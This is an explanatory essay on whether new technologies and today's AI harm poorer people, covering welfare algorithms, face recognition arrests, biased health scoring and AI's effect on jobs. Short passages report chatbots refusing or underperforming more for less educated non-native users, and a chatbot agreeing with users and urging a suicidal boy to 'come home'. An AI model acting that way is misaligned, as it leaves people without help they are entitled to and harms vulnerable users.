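New medicines and health services often reach rich people first, even when poor people need them more. Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000), in *Explaining trends in inequities*, proposed the "inverse equity hypothesis" to describe what happens next. Under this hypothesis, only better-off families use a new service at first, so their health improves and the health gap between rich and poor widens. Eventually the rich reach the lowest achievable levels of illness and death. The poor then gain better access and begin to catch up.

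Here is an invented example, with child deaths per 1,000 births:

| Stage | Rich | Poor | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new treatment | 40 | 100 | 60 | 2.5 |
| Mostly the rich use it | 20 | 90 | 70 | 4.5 |
| The poor gain access | 18 | 36 | 18 | 2.0 |

Inequality rises sharply in the second stage, although fewer poor children die than before. Victora and colleagues found a similar pattern in three sets of Brazilian data. The health gap between rich and poor children widened at some times and narrowed at others, while health improved in both groups.

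Later research supports the general pattern better than the explanation. *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) used 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries to examine how many women gave birth in a health facility. The gap between rich and poor was widest where about half of all births took place in a facility. At low coverage, the richest fifth of the population was far ahead of everyone else. Above about 60%, the main problem was that the poorest fifth lagged behind. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since there can't be much of a gap when almost everyone has a service. But *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* concludes that these arithmetic limits don't fully explain it.

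The poor can benefit from a technology while the rich still have more to gain from it. *How changes in coverage affect equity in maternal and child health interventions* (Victora, Barros and colleagues, 2012) compared surveys from 35 countries, taken nine years apart on average. Countries that expanded services fastest also tended to reduce inequality most, even though coverage among the richest fifth could still rise. Treated bednets, which protect children from malaria, were new at the time. In the countries that distributed them fastest, use rose almost as much among the poorest families as among the richest.

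Breast cancer screening is another exception. NTU 620 Lab's *Cancer screening* measures inequality with an index on which 1 means equality. The index was 14.57 in South Africa, where 10.5% of women had been screened, and 1.04 in Russia, where only 33.8% had. The researchers consider their results for four countries consistent with the hypothesis, but in Russia the gap had almost disappeared long before most women had access.

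Progress in narrowing the gap between rich and poor also depends on the kind of service. *Evolution in key indicators of maternal and child health* (Lee, Bolongaita and colleagues, 2024) found that average coverage rose in every wealth group across 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Between 1995 and 2017, the gap between the richest and poorest fifths fell from 36 to 19 percentage points for measles vaccination, but only from 35 to 28 for antenatal care. The researchers suggest that donors' priorities may explain some of the difference. Vaccination is also easier to deliver in occasional campaigns, whereas antenatal care requires a clinic that a pregnant woman can visit repeatedly.

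A health programme in Matlab, a district of Bangladesh, narrowed one gap between rich and poor and widened another. *Does health intervention improve socioeconomic inequalities of neonatal, infant and child mortality?* reports that the gap in child deaths narrowed in the area the programme served. The gap in newborn deaths widened there, probably because richer women made more use of the programme's maternity clinics.

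The last stage may never arrive. In Afghanistan, an index of maternal and child health coverage rose from 56.4% to 62.7% among the richest fifth between 2010/11 and 2022/23, but only from 30.9% to 31.8% among the poorest fifth, according to *Equity of maternal and child health services in Afghanistan*. At that rate, the poorest would take more than three centuries to reach the level the richest had in 2010. Medicine also keeps changing. *The line is drawn, the fate is cast*, a paper on health check-ups in China, discusses how innovations can open new gaps as older ones close, in which case poor people could gain from every innovation and still always be behind.

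### What separates the good cases from the bad

Economists usually ask first whether a machine replaces workers or makes them more productive. This distinction helps explain the handloom weavers' rise and fall, but not the harm from the cotton gin, which made pickers more valuable without replacing them. Acemoglu and Johnson add that wages are unlikely to rise unless workers can push for a share of the higher productivity. Workers usually do that by threatening to leave.

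The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about AI and political power, argues that ordinary people have bargaining power because the powerful need them. In one of its examples, from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers had the best weapons and dominated everyone else. Iron could equip whole armies, and power and wealth became more equal. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because planters badly needed enslaved people and responded with more force. Being needed gives people power only if they are free to refuse or strong enough to resist.

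Poor people can also gain as buyers, whatever happens to their jobs, but how much depends on what becomes cheaper. Food and money transfers matter a great deal to a poor household. Cheap cotton cloth did less for British workers, because much of it was exported while bread stayed expensive.

Public provision matters most when poor people need something they can't pay for. Vaccines reached many children whose families had no bargaining power, because governments and donors paid for them. The Green Revolution also depended on public money. M-PESA, a commercial mobile money service, could serve poor Kenyans profitably because each transfer cost so little. A technology can therefore reach poor people without the state providing it, but someone must have a reason to serve people with little money.

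It also matters whether the people harmed can vote or sue. Enslaved Americans could not vote, and the law treated them as property. Residents of smoky English districts had more rights, but the courts did not protect every district equally. In 1879 an appeal judge in *Sturges v Bridgman* remarked that what would be a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a wealthy part of London, would not necessarily be one in Bermondsey, which was poor and full of tanneries. The evidence for this condition is weaker than for the others, because places where poor people have legal and political rights tend to differ from other places in many other ways.

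### Remembered losers and delayed gains

In the online discussion, the commenter argued from every transformative technology that came to mind. A list made this way probably includes too many disasters. Weavers petitioned Parliament and farm labourers rioted, so historians have many records of them. No record identifies a child who was saved from dying of measles, and the parents may never know. Such gains are visible only in comparisons of large groups of people.

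People can also underestimate the harm technology did. Enslaved people left far fewer written records than their owners did, and people in a country that grew rich may prefer to remember its inventors. Studies that find a large fall in poverty also attract more attention than studies that find no effect. Counting famous examples on either side is therefore a poor way to estimate how often technology hurts the poor. Examples can still refute the claim that technology always hurts the poor, and the Green Revolution does that fairly well. Gollin and colleagues rank it among the most important economic events of the twentieth century, so it is hard to dismiss as minor.

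The other common mistake is treating a delayed gain as a harm. If a vaccine reaches rich children ten years before poor ones, the poor children are no worse off than if nobody had invented it. The cotton gin, by contrast, made many people's lives worse than they would have been without it. Delay still matters, because children die while they wait, and the estimates for high-yield crops show how large the losses from a ten-year delay can be. The remedy for delay is faster delivery, while harms such as chimney smoke require limits or compensation.

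Getting a technology late can harm people when others' use of it takes away something they relied on. If a bank closes its branches because most customers have moved to their phones, someone without a phone loses a service that used to work. Similarly, a farmer who can't grow the new wheat earns less when other farmers' use of it lowers the price of the old kind.

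## Who is harmed by AI systems in use today?

People who think AI already harms the underprivileged sometimes say that its harms fall "overwhelmingly" on that group. For this to be true, well-off people must suffer only a small part of the total harm. The best evidence for the claim is governments' use of software to help decide whose benefits to stop and whom to arrest.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

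Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It stopped their benefits and demanded back everything it had paid them, sometimes over a very small mistake, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, although nobody can say how many of the removals the debts caused.

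Software helped the Dutch tax office choose which parents to investigate. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the office began using a model in 2013 that learned from past cases which applications were likely to be wrong or fraudulent. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand without knowing why they had scored so high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Dutch News (2024) reported that the tax office also ran extra checks on around 11,000 parents because they had dual nationality, even though the law bars Dutch municipalities from recording second nationalities.

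The scandal began about nine years before the tax office introduced the model, so the model can't explain all of it. Officials, not software, decided that parents who made a small error had to repay the whole benefit. If the model had been perfectly fair, a different group of parents would have gone through the same ruinous procedure. But the benefit covers a larger share of poor parents' childcare fees, so they owed more for the same childcare and had less to pay it with. A legal adviser at the tax office wrote in a 2017 memo that stopping the benefits was illegal and that some parents deserved compensation. Her superiors did nothing, and the memo became public only in 2020.

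That year the cabinet decided to pay compensation, expecting several thousand victims, but 44,000 people received it. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The tax office's records show that many of these parents got a letter warning them that their benefits would stop, though the government had assumed they hadn't. The ministry replied that it couldn't judge the number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, at most 24,000 of the recipients were victims.

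Redress has also been slow. By September 2024, the agency had settled only 3,600 of the about 12,000 objections parents had lodged to its decisions, according to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024). The agency then caused an outcry by proposing to close cases with one-off payments of €5,000. NL Times had earlier reported an estimated cost of €11.7 billion for the whole operation.

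### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme affected about ten times as many people as the Dutch government has compensated, and its software was much cruder. The software compared two sets of records and did some division. This was simple automation rather than machine learning, though Robodebt often appears in lists of AI harms.

From July 2015, the welfare agency Centrelink compared the income people had reported with the tax office's records. Benefits depended on how much a person earned each fortnight. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the scheme took the tax office's figure for a longer period and divided it evenly among the fortnights, without evidence that the person had earned the same amount in each. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, the agency claimed it had overpaid them.

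Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. She then appears to have been earning that much while telling Centrelink that she earned nothing, and she gets a bill for benefits she was entitled to. The calculation works for someone with a steady salary but fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to need benefits.

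Many people paid these debts, lost their tax refunds to them, or had debt collectors pursue them. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, linked the scheme to at least three suicides in its 2023 report. It also found that some senior public servants knew the scheme was probably unlawful and covered this up, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*.

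Robodebt had more than 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt compensation is a win for victims* (2025). The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. Victims went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence their lawyers had not seen, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, The New Daily (2026) reports.

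The sums are modest for each victim. Under the proposal that went to the court, A$403.55 million of the new money would pay victims' claims, and most of the rest would go to the company that funded the lawsuit. If all 433,000 people claimed, the average payment would be about A$930. The proposed fixed payments ranged from A$350 to A$1,750. People who can show a personal injury, including psychiatric illness, can ask for up to A$50,000, but the first of these individual payments will not arrive until mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Anyone who did not register by May 2026 gets nothing from the new settlement.

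### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

American police use face recognition software to identify people in photographs. The software searches a large collection of pictures, often police mugshots, for similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the collection, the best match will be an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

This makes the next step of the investigation unreliable. Police often show a witness the matched photograph among several others. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), point out that the software picked the person in the matched photograph for looking like the suspect, while the others look less like him, so the witness tends to choose the same wrong person. At least seven wrongful arrests happened this way. In other cases, an officer compared the two pictures and accepted the match.

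In April 2025 a man sold a stolen car in a supermarket car park in Jacksonville, Florida. Face recognition software rated Jalil Richardson an 85% match for the seller. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he had been at work, but he spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children as a result, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor.

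The ACLU counted 14 such arrests in April 2026 and 15 by 10 June, when it published *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Both counts appear to omit Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in January 2025 over a bad cheque that somebody had presented in Kentucky while he was at work in Nebraska. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, he resembled the man on the security video only in being Black and having facial hair. His name is not on the ACLU's April list, and the fifteenth case appears to be Richardson's, so the known total is at least 16.

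Sixteen people in about seven years is far fewer than Robodebt harmed, but it is certainly an undercount, because police seldom have to disclose that they used the software. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail, they concealed its use from the court that issued the warrant.

Most people known to have been arrested this way are Black. Yu and Wessler cite studies in which the software produced more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the old. Several recent victims are white, including Williams, whom guards detained while she was helping her daughter deliver food. The lists don't record income, so they aren't direct evidence that poor people are more exposed, but they do show how much a few weeks in jail can harm someone who can't afford to miss work.

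Some police forces have changed their practice. Detroit made three of the known arrests, and under a 2024 settlement its officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. Its searches have since fallen by 91% from their 2023 level, according to a summary of press reports, OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arresting someone on an uncorroborated AI match, and that the detective could not claim immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Under the police department's own policy, a match was already only a lead.

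Other victims have not yet been compensated. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail over thefts in North Dakota, is suing the city of Fargo for $10 million. The city accepts that the arrest may have been wrong but denies breaking the law. It also acknowledges that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

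### Predicting cost in place of need

Face recognition harmed these people because it made mistakes, but an algorithm in American health care harmed patients even though it worked as designed.

Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as visits from a nurse. Its developers chose future medical costs as the measure of who was sickest. This is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want. Sick people usually cost more, but Black Americans had received less care than white Americans with the same illnesses, so they had cost less. The algorithm predicted that their costs would stay lower, and so rated them as healthier than they were.

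Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of almost 50,000 patients at one large hospital. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score, but would have made up 46.5% if the hospital had chosen patients by illness instead.

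The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. It would have passed an audit that tested only whether its predictions came true, and predicting cost more accurately would not have reduced the bias. The bias fell by 84% when the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the target to a mixture of cost and health.

These patients kept the care they already had, and they may never have known that the programme existed. This sort of harm is easy to miss, because a patient who doesn't get a nurse's visit receives no letter to appeal against. The study also shows a harm by race, not by income. The two overlap in the United States, but the study doesn't show that poor white patients were harmed in the same way.

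### Worse answers for some users

Chatbots can treat users differently based on information about them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this by giving three language models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of an invented user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They then compared the answers with those the models gave without a biography.

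The models answered less accurately when the user had little education or was not a native speaker of English, and the drop was largest for users in both groups. Some of the difference came from refusals. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer about 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. Missing knowledge doesn't explain these refusals, because the model answered the same questions for other users.

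This is a clean experiment, since only the biography changed, but it is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary use. Few people describe their schooling to a chatbot, although their spelling could hint at it, as could earlier conversations if the model stores them. Much more capable models have also replaced the three tested (the others were GPT-4 and Llama 3). The result is good evidence that a chatbot can behave this way, but not of how often people encounter the problem today.

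The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists from every region of the world, contains broader evidence on languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but even models built for dozens of languages work well in only a few of them. The panel cites recent studies in which the gap between languages was not narrowing. Machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and told patients they had received intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text.

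The language people speak is only partly related to their income. A rich Eritrean gets the same bad translation as a poor one, but is more likely to read English or know a doctor to ask.

### Sexual deepfakes and data work

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. The UN panel reports that about 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, but this figure probably measures only deepfake pornography, about which the panel makes a similar point elsewhere. In 11 countries of the global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025.

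The victims are overwhelmingly female, but they aren't always poor. Film stars, politicians and journalists are frequent targets because pictures of them are easy to find. Children count as underprivileged if the term includes people without a political voice, since they can't vote and depend on adults to defend them. A wealthy actress counts only if being a woman is enough, and she can pay a lawyer to get the video taken down, which a schoolgirl usually can't.

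The people who prepare data for AI fit the description better. In 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of violence and child sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train its software to recognise such text. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract with their employer, Sama, set an hourly rate of $12.50. Low pay alone doesn't prove that the job left them worse off, since other work in Nairobi may have paid no better. The stronger complaint is that reading such material all day left some of them with lasting distress. The UN panel lists data labelling among the parts of the AI supply chain whose effects need more research.

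### Harms that reach the well-off

Criminals who use AI for fraud have good reason to target people and companies with money rather than people with no savings, and those who use it to break into computers often attack businesses. If an attack shuts down a bank or hospital, the people who rely on it may suffer whatever their income. Poor people lose less money to scams, but a small loss can harm them more than a larger one harms someone wealthier. The UN panel adds that safeguards designed for rich countries may miss scams elsewhere, such as a mobile-money scam in a local East African language.

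Chatbots can also contribute to mental health crises. They tend to agree with their users, because people prefer to be agreed with, and this can encourage paranoid or suicidal thoughts. The panel describes the case of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long, sexually explicit conversations with a chatbot. In their last exchange, it urged him to "come home" to it. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions.

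Nothing suggests that these users are mainly poor. People in rich countries use chatbots far more than people in poor ones, so they are more exposed to this harm. Poorer users may still be more vulnerable if they turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist, but that is a guess.

It is even harder to say which social class political deepfakes harm most. Between July 2023 and July 2024, researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries. Voters received calls in which a clone of one head of state's voice urged them not to vote in a primary election. The head of state was about as privileged as anyone can be, and the voters came from all sorts of backgrounds.

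### Adding up the harms

Comparing all these harms would require a count of victims by income, and no such count exists. Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, but a single incident can have many victims. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 815* covers wrongful arrests by police departments across the United States. Another entry has a single press report attached and names seven people whom police had arrested. A scheme like Robodebt, which had 433,000 victims, could also be one entry.

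Even careful counts of wrongful arrests involving face recognition disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, and a month later the ACLU listed 14. Both counts depend on which cases reach a lawyer or a newspaper. This kind of reporting could make poor people's share of AI harms look smaller or larger than it is. Poor people may find it harder to get anyone to listen, but civil rights groups look specifically for cases of discrimination, and no similar groups look for rich people who were overcharged.

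The databases also don't record how often people used a system without incident. Police in Western Australia do publish such figures. In a trial of live face recognition, they scanned more than 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The police gave the error rate as 0.0009% of all faces scanned, but the figure that matters to someone an officer has stopped is the share of alerts that were wrong, which was almost 4%. To learn whether a system harms poor people more, researchers would need both rates for each income group.

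The UN panel's summary nevertheless concludes, after describing sexual deepfakes, chatbot-related deaths, disinformation and cyberattacks, that "many of these harms fall disproportionately on already disadvantaged populations". The panel's members broadly agree on the report, which gives this sentence some authority. But the sentence has no citation, and the evidence elsewhere in the report mostly concerns women, children, racial minorities, speakers of neglected languages and the global South. These groups face real disadvantages, but being disadvantaged in these ways is not the same as being poor. The panel also warns that research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking places, so harms in poor countries may be larger than anyone has measured. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

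It is much easier to defend the claim that many of the people harmed by AI today are underprivileged, or that the underprivileged are harmed disproportionately, than the claim that those harmed are overwhelmingly underprivileged. The stronger claim is true of automated welfare decisions, because a system that checks only people on means-tested benefits can hardly harm anyone else. It may be true of data work. There is almost no evidence for it in the case of fraud, cyberattacks and chatbots, and those harms affect far more people than face recognition arrests do.

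## Does AI threaten the jobs of the poor or of the well paid?

Before chatbots became popular, many economists expected AI to continue the pattern of the twentieth-century United States, where new technology shifted demand away from low-paid occupations. Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri (2023), in *Technology’s Bifurcated Bite*, cited research suggesting that AI would also leave low-income countries further behind. But they thought generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, might have a different effect because it helps with writing, legal analysis and programming. People who do that work usually have degrees and good salaries, so AI could reverse the pattern.

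### Which jobs could AI do?

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) strongly supports the case for a reversal. It estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. Announcing the report in August, the World Bank (2026) added that AI could make another 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% elsewhere more productive. The share of jobs at risk is therefore more than three times as large in rich countries, while the share that could benefit is only slightly larger.

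These figures rest on an index of jobs' "exposure" to generative AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, built the index with a Polish research institute. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes the method. The index's developers took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations and scored how easily generative AI could do each one, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert judgement and an AI model. For each occupation, they calculated the average score and how much the scores varied.

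The variation in scores among a job's tasks helps separate jobs that AI might replace from jobs it might improve. Suppose every task of a data-entry clerk scores about 0.7 out of 1. Half of an office manager's tasks, such as drafting reports, score 0.8, while the other half, such as settling quarrels among staff, score 0.2. The manager's average is 0.5, but no employer could hand the whole job to software. Jobs with high and even scores, like the clerk's, therefore count as candidates for automation, while jobs like the manager's count as candidates for help from AI.

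Calling a job exposed means only that AI could affect it. The index leaves out what the software costs and whether anyone buys it. It also uses the same list of tasks for a clerk in Mali as for a clerk in Poland. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that people in poorer countries do less analytical work even within the same occupation, so the index probably overstates AI's effects there. On the other hand, a fixed list of tasks doesn't account for what better AI or robots will do. Still, the main indices of exposure to generative AI all rank office work as the most exposed, and the World Bank's *From predictions to practice* found that one such index matches where people actually use AI.

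In the foreword to the World Bank's report, by contrast, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that AI could automate "more than a third" of jobs in high-income economies and less than a tenth in developing ones. The World Bank doesn't explain the discrepancy, but Gill probably used a different measure for each group. In high-income countries, the jobs AI could automate and the jobs it could improve add up to 32.9%, or 34% in the ILO's own model. His figure for developing economies fits only the jobs AI could automate, because the total there is 20.7%. If this explanation is right, his figure for rich countries is more than double the share of jobs AI could automate there. Some researchers also get higher numbers than the World Bank because they count the most exposed half of occupations, while the bank counts roughly the top quarter.

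Exposure also rises with income within countries. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. Gmyrek and colleagues found the same pattern in all 16 Latin American and West African countries for which they had such data, though the difference was much smaller in Chile. Below the median income, they found only the mildest level of exposure, for example among drivers and sales workers.

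The jobs that AI could automate are higher up the pay scale than those that earlier technologies threatened. Some belong to well-paid programmers and financial specialists, but many pay close to the median. Clerical jobs are the largest example, and women hold most of them. In high-income countries, about 17% of women work in jobs at risk of automation, compared with about 11% of men.

### Fewer first jobs

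The best-known evidence that people are already losing work to AI comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026.

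After 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so AI has not caused mass unemployment.

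Employers seem to have done this by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

One explanation for the decline other than AI is that higher interest rates made companies cautious about hiring. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a February note, argues that rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The August paper supports this. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result. The gap also kept growing long after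 rates had peaked.

Education is a harder problem, because exposed jobs usually require a degree, so anything else that reduced demand for young graduates would look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for education, the 18 points shrink to 9. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, 8 points remain, which is too few to rule out chance. However, allowing for education may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may be replacing what graduates learn at university.

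Other researchers found evidence on both sides in 2026. Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in US government records, which makes it less likely that ADP's customers are unusual. But Tucker and two other teams also found that more and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT existed. Rodgers and Kassens describe an economy in which companies neither hire nor fire much, which would hurt young people even without AI because they are the ones looking for a first job. National surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and don't measure what AI caused. AI is probably part of the explanation, given that the gap has grown from 15% to 19% in a year and is concentrated where AI replaces tasks, but the 19% is not a count of jobs AI destroyed.

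Outside rich countries, the effect so far looks weaker. In a study cited by the World Bank, Huang and colleagues examined job advertisements in 84 economies. After ChatGPT's release, postings for work that AI could do fell clearly in high-income countries, but elsewhere the fall was small and could have been due to chance. China is an exception, with the decline concentrated in entry-level and high-wage jobs, especially in large and prosperous cities.

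### Is a young graduate underprivileged?

It makes more sense to judge whether people are underprivileged by what they can expect to earn over their lives and who can support them in the meantime than by their current income and wealth. A 23-year-old who can't find a programming job has little income and usually little wealth, but the same is true of almost every student, including the children of millionaires. Judged by expected earnings and support, most American graduates are fairly well off, even when they are unemployed. A graduate with large debts and poor parents may not be, but payroll records don't include parents' earnings.

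The people affected also include non-graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, though that age group is small and its figures fluctuate. Customer service, one of the exposed occupations, has long been a way into office work for people who didn't go to university. If AI closes that route, the people who lose it will have fewer alternatives than computer science graduates do.

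The young women who would once have become telephone operators found other work after AT&T automated the exchanges. Young workers today have only partly managed this. Growth in occupations less exposed to AI made up for most of the jobs missing from the exposed ones, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample still fell by about 2%, while it grew in every older age group.

### Do weaker workers catch up?

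AI could help less skilled people by letting them do work that used to take years of experience. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff became about 15% more productive when they used an AI assistant. The World Bank cites their study as evidence that AI helps less experienced people catch up. It also cites a study in which an AI navigation system narrowed the productivity gap between more and less skilled taxi drivers by 14%.

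AI helps beginners most, but companies have become less willing to hire them. One possible reason is that a company whose beginners work faster needs fewer of them unless it has more customers. Higher output doesn't guarantee higher pay either. If software makes a job easier to learn, more people can do it, and the World Bank points out that wages will then fall unless demand for the work grows. Making the job easier to learn would help people who could never have got it before, but hurt those who spent years learning it.

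In Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave small business owners an AI mentor that they could consult on WhatsApp about matters such as stock, customers and marketing. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, but those whose businesses were doing badly did worse than they would have without it. According to the World Bank, the struggling owners more often followed generic advice even when it didn't suit their business, while the successful ones asked more specific questions and carried out the advice better.

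The results may differ from those in customer support because the work is different. A support agent gets one problem at a time, and the company usually knows what a good answer looks like. A shopkeeper has to decide what to ask, judge whether the advice fits and then risk money on it. AI may therefore narrow gaps between people in well-defined tasks and widen them where users have to supply the judgement. A few studies can't establish this as a rule, but Google DeepMind's 2026 trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone gives it some support, as stronger students gained most.

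Poor people can gain a lot from AI even if others gain more. In Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped small farmers plan for the season, and some saved as much as $560. A forecast is easier to use well than a chatbot because the farmer doesn't have to know what to ask. In Bangladesh, AI enabled clinics to screen nearly 40% more patients a day for a diabetic eye disease.

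These results support the view that poor people have the most to gain, because tutors, farm advisers and eye specialists are scarce where they live. But the results come from particular projects. The World Bank reports that fewer than 0.2% of published articles on AI in health care provide causal evidence of how AI affects quality or efficiency in places with few resources.

### Low exposure and missing access

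A job can be safe from AI because AI is of little use in it. Most farm labourers won't lose their jobs to a chatbot, but AI won't raise their pay much either. Even where AI could help, many people have no way to use it.

| Countries by income | Jobs exposed to generative AI (ILO model) | Internet users who used ChatGPT (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 34% | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 25% | 5.8% |
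| Lower-middle | 20% | 4.7% |
| Low | 11% | 0.7% |

An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although exposure was only about three times as high. The kinds of jobs people do therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The gap is even wider for whole populations, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online. The figure for upper-middle-income countries is too low because the data miss much of China's traffic. Use has surely grown everywhere since April 2025.

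Surveys of businesses in 2026 show a smaller gap. On average, 20% of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. Among firms with 5 to 19 workers, the shares were roughly a fifth in the six countries and a quarter in the United States. But only 10% of firms in the six countries used AI to run whole processes or to work independently, compared with 24% of American firms. The surveys leave out informal businesses and those with fewer than five workers, and more than half of all workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

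Little of AI's potential may reach the poorest countries. In Mali, about 12% of workers have jobs that are exposed to generative AI, according to Gmyrek and colleagues, but only a tenth of those workers have internet access, so just 1.2% of the workforce is both exposed and online. Shop assistants could use AI to check stock or answer customers' questions, but only 4.3% of them are online in Guinea-Bissau, compared with nearly all in Poland.

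Lack of internet access keeps fewer people from losing work to AI than from benefiting from it. Jobs that AI could automate are mostly office jobs, and offices tend to have internet access even in poor countries. In low-income countries, 72% of the graduates who hold such jobs are already online. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore expect developing countries to feel the disruption sooner than the benefits.

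Language is another barrier. The World Bank reports that large language models were about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. It also reports that ChatGPT recognises only 10% to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. Newer models may do better.

If rich countries keep adopting AI faster, they will pull further ahead. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and about two-thirds of that difference comes from faster adoption. Workers in poor countries would still be better off than without AI. The gap would mostly come from AI arriving later in poor countries, as with vaccines that reach rich children first, unless richer competitors take away business that poor countries already have.

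### Office jobs in poorer countries

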